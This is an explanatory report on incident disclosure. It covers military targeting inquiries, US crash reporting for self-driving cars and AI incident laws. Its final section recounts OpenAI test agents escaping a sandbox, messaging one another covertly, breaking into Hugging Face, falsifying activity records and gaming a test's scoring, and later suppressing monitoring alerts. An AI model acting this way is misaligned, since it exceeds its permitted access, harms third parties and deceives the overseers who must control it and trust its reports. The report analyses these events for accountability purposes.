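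The UK Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in May 2004 in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label were broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was short of communications equipment that would have given the Patriot crew a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms.

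In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its study *Patriot System Performance*. It described a largely automatic operating procedure in which crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. There were two shootdowns, about one per 20,000 sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was enough to kill three people. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

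A human decision was therefore a weak safeguard when the crew had a minute to decide, little outside information and training that encouraged them to agree with the computer. If Bloomberg's sources are right about Minab, some of the same conditions may have existed there, although planners had far longer than a minute to check the building, which was a fixed target.

Several circumstances made the Patriot findings easier to publish. The main invasion was over, and the United States had quickly acknowledged that a Patriot had probably hit the Tornado. British deaths gave a second government its own reason to investigate, and British forces routinely published summaries of aircraft accidents. The Defense Science Board released a short summary and kept the full study secret. Even so, the two publications took about 14 and 22 months to appear, so nine months of silence about Minab is not unusual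 in itself, although the reported plan to wait for an election is harder to defend.

The continuing war with Iran also gives the Pentagon a stronger reason to protect its current targeting methods than it had in 2005. But it could follow the Patriot example and disclose in a published summary whether Maven recommended the school, when anyone last checked the site's entry, and whether staff saw a warning. Iran could use little of this to protect a real military target.

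## Compulsory crash reports for self-driving vehicles

A company that runs driverless cars in the United States must report a serious crash to the federal government within five days, even if it is sure its software was not at fault. The government then publishes most of the report. The company therefore has much less say over disclosure than a city, a hospital or the Pentagon does. It still chooses how to describe the crash and whether to publish the mileage that would show how unusual it was.

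### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. Before 2021, it had few timely sources of information about crashes involving automated driving, and manufacturers differed in what they sent. On June 29, 2021, NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order requires crash reports only from the companies it names, which include carmakers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers, and not from private drivers.

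The order covers both automated driving systems and driver assistance. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout. For both, the order covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by having the software hand back control just before impact.

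NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, sets these deadlines. Each row covers crashes that don't fit a row above it.

| What happened | Self-driving car | Car with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
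| Property damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Criteria such as airbag deployment and towing leave a company little room to dispute whether it must report a crash. The company must report a crash as soon as it hears an allegation of one, from any source, without waiting to verify it. It must also report a crash in which its car made no contact if someone alleges that the car contributed, for example by braking sharply. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, first decides whether its product may have played a part.

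A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports every month and compares them with police reports, news stories and driver complaints to see whether companies have left anything out.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The first version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2023 amendment allowed five days for self-driving crashes that led only to a tow or an airbag deployment. The industry had sought this change early on, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The current version, in force since June 16, 2025, allows five days for all serious crashes.

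It also added the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes of self-driving cars. Previously, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Excluding such events makes the data easier to compare with police records, but a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new rule rather than better driving. Companies also now have to estimate the damage, which brings back a little of the judgement that the order otherwise avoids.

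The loss is greater for cars with driver assistance. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, pointed out that a crash no longer has to be reported, even if it wrecks the car, as long as nobody goes to hospital, no airbag goes off and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending its authority to collect the reports. Some respondents wanted it to collect near misses, mileage or independently verified data. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, and kept the order unchanged. It expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes of self-driving cars and 3,700 on crashes involving driver assistance, not counting updates. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would make the duty more durable because the current order lasts only three years.

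### California's crash and disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report every crash that causes a death, an injury or any property damage, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the reports.

Companies with a testing permit also file a yearly disengagement report. A disengagement happens when the automation fails, or when safety requires the test driver to take over. The companies list these events along with the miles they drove, so anyone can calculate miles per disengagement, and for years journalists ranked companies by that figure.

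The ranking was close to worthless because each company decided which takeovers were necessary for safety. Apple at first counted every takeover and reported roughly one disengagement per mile. In mid-2018 it began to count only those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and its figure fell to about one per 2,000 miles, largely because of the new counting method.

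Even with a common definition of disengagement, a company that tested on quiet suburban roads would look better than one that tested in central San Francisco. The measure could also make testing more dangerous, since a company improves its score if its drivers hesitate to take the wheel. It covers only testing, so a robotaxi service can carry thousands of paying passengers without appearing in the figures. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on system failures.

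### What companies can black out

NHTSA lets companies claim that three items on the federal form are confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the company's own narrative of the crash. A company has to justify the claim and mark the specific words it wants to hide, and NHTSA can reject the claim.

Most companies rarely withhold the narrative from their crash reports. A typical Waymo narrative gives the street, what each vehicle was doing and where they touched. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, so most of the driver-assistance reports in the database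 have no narrative.

Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, when other vehicles hit their 2020 Model 3s, which had stopped in live motorway lanes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that driver assistance was on in both cars and that Tesla gave their speed as 0 mph. Tesla blacked out all three fields that might help to show whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars.

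Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, revealed the link between these crashes and the software by matching the reports to local news stories, using fields Tesla couldn't hide, such as the city, car model and time. The two drivers' families may have had no other way to find out that Tesla had reported the crashes to the government as driver-assistance cases.

Tesla treated its Austin robotaxis the same way for most of a year, arguing that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reprints them. In six, the Tesla was stationary when another road user ran into it. In others, the car hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electricity pole while the software was driving.

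In one of the most informative cases, a car with its self-driving system engaged hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. According to the narrative, the car had stopped and wouldn't continue, so a remote human operator took control and drove it over a kerb into the fence. Anyone reading only the public fields would have blamed the software. A second crash, into a construction barricade, happened in much the same way. Better steering software would not have prevented either crash, though software that didn't get stuck might have.

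Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, concluded that the narratives Tesla had hidden largely cleared the company of blame. Tesla's newer robotaxi narratives were still public in July, according to Electrek (2026), but its driver-assistance narratives were not.

Even a published narrative is the company's own account of the crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the narratives of self-driving crashes, and compared the results with the form's tick-box answers. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, at least 20 had a narrative that didn't mention it. Of 241 narratives about crashes with injuries, at least 18 left out the injury. The same forms record these facts elsewhere, so the omissions aren't cover-ups, but a researcher who reads only the narratives will underestimate how serious the crashes were.

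Jang also looked at 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other party. The language model identified only seven of these correctly from the narratives. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events, although some of the misses may be the model's own errors.

### Companies that don't know about their own crashes

A company has to report a crash only once it has received notice of it, which is much more likely with some cars than others. Robotaxis record their surroundings and stay connected to their operator, while a privately owned car may send no data.

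Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance was involved in two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford learned of the first after two weeks from a social media post, and of the second after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted the company, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Ford did not miss any deadline by learning of the crashes late. Its cars sent it data on the system's performance, but Ford had not designed that channel to report crashes.

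Tesla's 85% share of reports may therefore partly reflect good data links. Lambert also believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than drivers of any other make. Nobody can tell from the reports alone how much of the share comes from these factors and how much from a higher crash rate.

The rule gives a carmaker little reason to improve its data links, since it must report every crash it detects. Consumer Reports suggested that any company able to monitor its vehicles should be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not just the car. That is true, but it didn't help in San Antonio, where notice came from a stranger's post.

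### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

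It is debatable whether any driver could have avoided the first impact. The second movement was plainly an AI failure, and Cruise did not clearly disclose it to regulators.

Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and NHTSA the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that it had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had intended to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. It said that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing the video properly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew of it before the meetings. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

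The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the complete video, received it on October 13, and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. The department's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

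The financial penalties came later and were small for a company of this size.

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete reports under the Standing General Order | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

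The total of about $2.1 million is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run a driverless service in its home city. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The crash and its aftermath surely contributed, but Cruise was losing a great deal of money anyway.

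Several features of the reporting system made the omission hard to sustain. At the time, the order required a report on a pedestrian crash within a day, so Cruise had to give a written account before it knew what others would find. More than one agency heard its account, and the agencies could compare what they had been told. The car had recorded the event, and the DMV could demand the recording and suspend Cruise's permits without first winning a lawsuit. At Minab, by contrast, the Pentagon held the records, ran the inquiry and decided when to publish.

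The case also involved a badly injured woman in a busy street, with emergency crews at the scene. If the same software fault had made the car pull over with nobody underneath, it would have harmed no one. Cruise would have had nothing to report and might not have noticed the fault.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human baseline

The order has produced better research than the other reporting regimes, mainly because one company, Waymo, also discloses its mileage. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and its mileage from the company. They calculated human crash rates from police records and traffic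 data for the same places, road types and kinds of vehicle.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those causing an injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common, although 56.7 million miles is too little to rule out an increase in the rarest types.

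Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution. Waymo publishes the identifying numbers of the crash reports it uses, so anyone can repeat the count of crashes, but readers have to take the mileage on trust.

The choice of human baseline matters too. Police never hear about many crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. On its current figures, covering 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers 3.77, a difference of 82%. Without the correction the human rate would be:

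3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles

The difference would then be about 74%. The correction flatters Waymo somewhat, but most of its advantage remains without it.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They removed Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes by human drivers. They narrowed 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 actual crashes on public roads. They read the narratives and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police. They decided that 22% met this test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

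Those 64 crashes happened over almost 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or about 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The study was still a preprint in July 2026, and its central judgement is subjective, but the researchers had no stake in the company and reached a broadly similar result.

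IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash-rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but this means very little because its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two crashes.

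Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard. The human figures include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA considers that standard much too low. The drivers on a city's roads are the right comparison if the city wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with sober professionals, which neither study provides, and neither covers motorways.

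Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 52% of the driverless cars in Jang's crashes had no passenger. In the crashes that Jang compared with human ones, someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty self-driving car and 44% of those involving an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes, and that part of the gap isn't evidence of better driving. Empty seats can't explain why Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

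Jang's study needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars ran into the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as another vehicle ran into them (ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the two are equally common. However, the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often a company's cars crash.

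The data are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver in a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might mistake these for the whole industry's crashes. Using tows to measure severity is also misleading, because operators tow a self-driving car that can't restart its automation even if the damage is minor.

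### The five tests and the missing miles

| Record | Fixed trigger | Event-level record | AI identified | Cause described | Exposure known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports, self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, but companies may hide the version | Usually, in the company's words | Only if the company publishes its miles |
| Federal reports, driver assistance | Yes, once the company hears of the crash | Yes | Yes, but companies may hide the version | Rarely, because of Tesla's redactions | No |
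| California crash reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the company's words | Partly, from yearly test miles |
| California disengagement reports | No, the company judges | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes, for testing |

The federal reports on self-driving cars come closer to passing all five tests than any record from cities, hospitals or data breaches. They lack only a compulsory count of miles driven. California's disengagement reports include that count, but each company sets its own definition of a disengagement.

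IIHS judged 89 Waymo crashes and 50 Cruise crashes to be police-reportable, including those with a human supervisor on board. Without comparable mileage for Cruise, these counts don't show which company's cars crashed more often. Police-reportable crashes made up 35% of Cruise's total, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise's crashes may have been worse, or the other companies may have been more diligent about reporting trivial ones.

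Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, and the figures make it look good, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of voluntary disclosure would predict. But a small company may withhold its mileage only because a few early crashes would give it an alarming and unreliable crash rate, so silence doesn't always mean a bad record.

NHTSA says it doesn't require mileage because the order exists to find defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and because it can ask for mileage when it investigates. But a defect often shows up first as a rising crash rate, which can't be calculated without mileage. At its current rate, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes in 50 million miles and 182 in 271 million, with no change in how well its cars drive. The published reports would look the same if another operator's software were getting worse while its fleet grew.

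## Incident laws for AI developers and the Hugging Face break-in

If a robotaxi in the United States bumps a parked van, the robotaxi's operator has to report the crash to the federal government. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, but California's law on AI incidents apparently didn't require OpenAI to report it.

That law covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. They often use a new model in their own tests and research before any customer can. The developer is then also the deployer, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows the model exists. The model can also fail in an unusual way, by getting around restrictions its developer has set.

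### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
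- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

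The reporting threshold is so high that a developer would not have to report the theft of an entire model if nobody was hurt. S. 4656, the Senate bill on military AI, would require a report of such a theft within 72 hours.

California's legislators knowingly narrowed the law. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to cases that result in harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally also became confidential. The state now receives summaries of them, normally every three months.

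A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the state must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the report to name the model or give the cause. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

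SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, which makes them regulator-only. After considering trade secrets and security, the office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't list other AI developers as recipients, even though they might be about to make the same mistake.

From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. No such report exists yet. So few companies train models of this size that the office may find it hard to say anything useful about an incident without revealing which company was involved.

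The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. If a large developer gets this wrong, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but must first find out that the event happened.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for powerful general-purpose models and one for AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants.

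| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | The state | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2025 |
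| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same day, but EU lawmakers backed the later dates in the table.

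Both European duties concern "serious incidents", which have to lead to actual harm. The harm can be death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The definition is broader than California's because one badly injured person or one case of unlawful discrimination can be enough. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines to Article 55, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

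The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, so for medical devices Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. If diagnostic software missed more tumours in one ethnic group than in others, the manufacturer might have to report the injuries to patients under the Regulation and the discrimination under Article 73.

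Under all these laws, the company decides first whether it has something to report, and none of them requires anyone to publish an individual report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's compulsory data breach notices.

### Who knew about the break-in, and when

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, without some of the safeguards its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Without being told to, the agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

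OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after agents' activity caused an outage. The people leading the response did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed.

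The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday, July 11, and lasted about two and a half days. The company detected and stopped the intrusion, then told the public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run "end to end" by AI agents and said that the company had reported it to law enforcement. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and it wrongly suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model that had none.

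On July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. Staff connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and on July 21 the company notified Hugging Face and published a first account (OpenAI, 2026). This was about eight weeks after the first warning signs and five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Hugging Face could notice the failure but couldn't trace it, because only OpenAI had the records that linked the attack to its tests. OpenAI had not noticed the failure. It later estimated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. At the time, OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the attack.

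California disputes part of this chronology. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company learned of the attack from its own alert and was the one to notify Hugging Face. If OpenAI did need the victim to tell it, it might never have noticed an attack on a company with weaker defences. Dated alerts and emails should settle the order of events if the case goes to trial.

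### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office later added that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the four categories in SB 53 clearly don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth covers deceptive models. It excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills on set tasks, not to see whether agents would attack a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover that test.

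The other two parts of the definition are harder to meet. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also doubted that a break-in with limited costs and no injuries showed a materially increased risk of mass casualties. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

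Some of the missing evidence came out on August 26, when OpenAI published a report on its own inquiry and outside researchers published a separate report. The outside researchers found that agents had falsified parts of their activity records. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification was aimed at the test's scoring, not its monitoring. But OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models could now cause "loss-of-control incidents", and the state could quote those statements against it on the question of risk. Snow's view may still be right, but he gave it two weeks before the most directly relevant evidence became public.

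Arnold and Llerena see a flaw in the law's design. Someone has to investigate an incident to know whether it involved deception or raised the risk of a catastrophe, but the state is supposed to learn of the incident from the company's report. The company therefore has to answer the hardest questions before anyone else knows about the incident.

The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Journalists can't find out by requesting the report from the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

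A later case may fit the law's definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether their behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### What the invited investigators added

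OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

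OpenAI first described the agents as trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them.

Storing the answers more securely would not have removed the agents' motive. A better remedy would be to remove impossible tasks and train agents to stop when they can't succeed honestly. OpenAI's figures support this, since none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Any other developer that uses the same test would want to know these figures.

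The terms of the investigation left out some of the most important questions. OpenAI limited METR to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a description of the terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

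METR took no payment, but it accepted credits for using OpenAI's models and spent about $400,000 worth of them. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledged that this influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply trying to control the findings. After a first visit of two days, the company invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide fuller data after the investigators had pointed out gaps. OpenAI itself also disclosed the warning signs from May, which METR had no permission to look for. But outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its staff understood in May. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew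 and when the company knew it".

### California's lawsuit

State officials wanted more information than OpenAI had volunteered. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to preserve all materials related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

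Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from these practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

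Much of the case concerns disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

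No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that opened a forbidden web page might count the same as one that broke into a company. METR, an outside group, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the state's figure is right, a single company knew of nearly twice as many, although METR may have used a different definition.

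OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI has a point about its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's first account. But in its reply, OpenAI didn't address the charge that it withheld details of other incidents.

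### What would otherwise have stayed private

The table shows how the main facts about OpenAI's agents first reached the public.

| Fact | First disclosed by | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 | It was the victim |
| The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI linked its own alert to a break-in that was already public |
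| Agents had used a few accounts on other companies' services | OpenAI, July 28 | OpenAI's review of the break-in |
| About 700 agents took part, and some falsified their records | METR, August 26 | OpenAI invited METR to investigate |
| OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May | OpenAI, August 26 | OpenAI's decision to publish a report |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, as the state alleges | California, November 16 | The attorney general's investigation |

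The public might have learned none of this if the victim had not detected the attack and been willing to talk about it. OpenAI did disclose a less serious escape without pressure from a victim. On July 20, the day before it admitted its part in the break-in, it said it had paused a different unreleased model after that model escaped from a test and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But GitHub is public, so other people could have seen the post.

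In a third case, neither the developer nor the victim made an announcement. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, according to Reuters reporting that Mission Local cites. The public learned of it only months later, from journalists.

The victim's resources also matter. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own AI tools for spotting intruders and the staff to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. A small firm might have missed the break-in or blamed an ordinary criminal. Only OpenAI would then have had evidence that an AI had escaped, and it would have had no clear duty under SB 53 to report it.

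Hugging Face's openness also put pressure on OpenAI to say more. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account with contributions from OpenAI, and OpenAI added seven points to its own first statement. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives across the industry were pressing OpenAI for a full explanation. OpenAI promised one "in the coming weeks" and delivered it on August 26.

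### Confidential reports or publication

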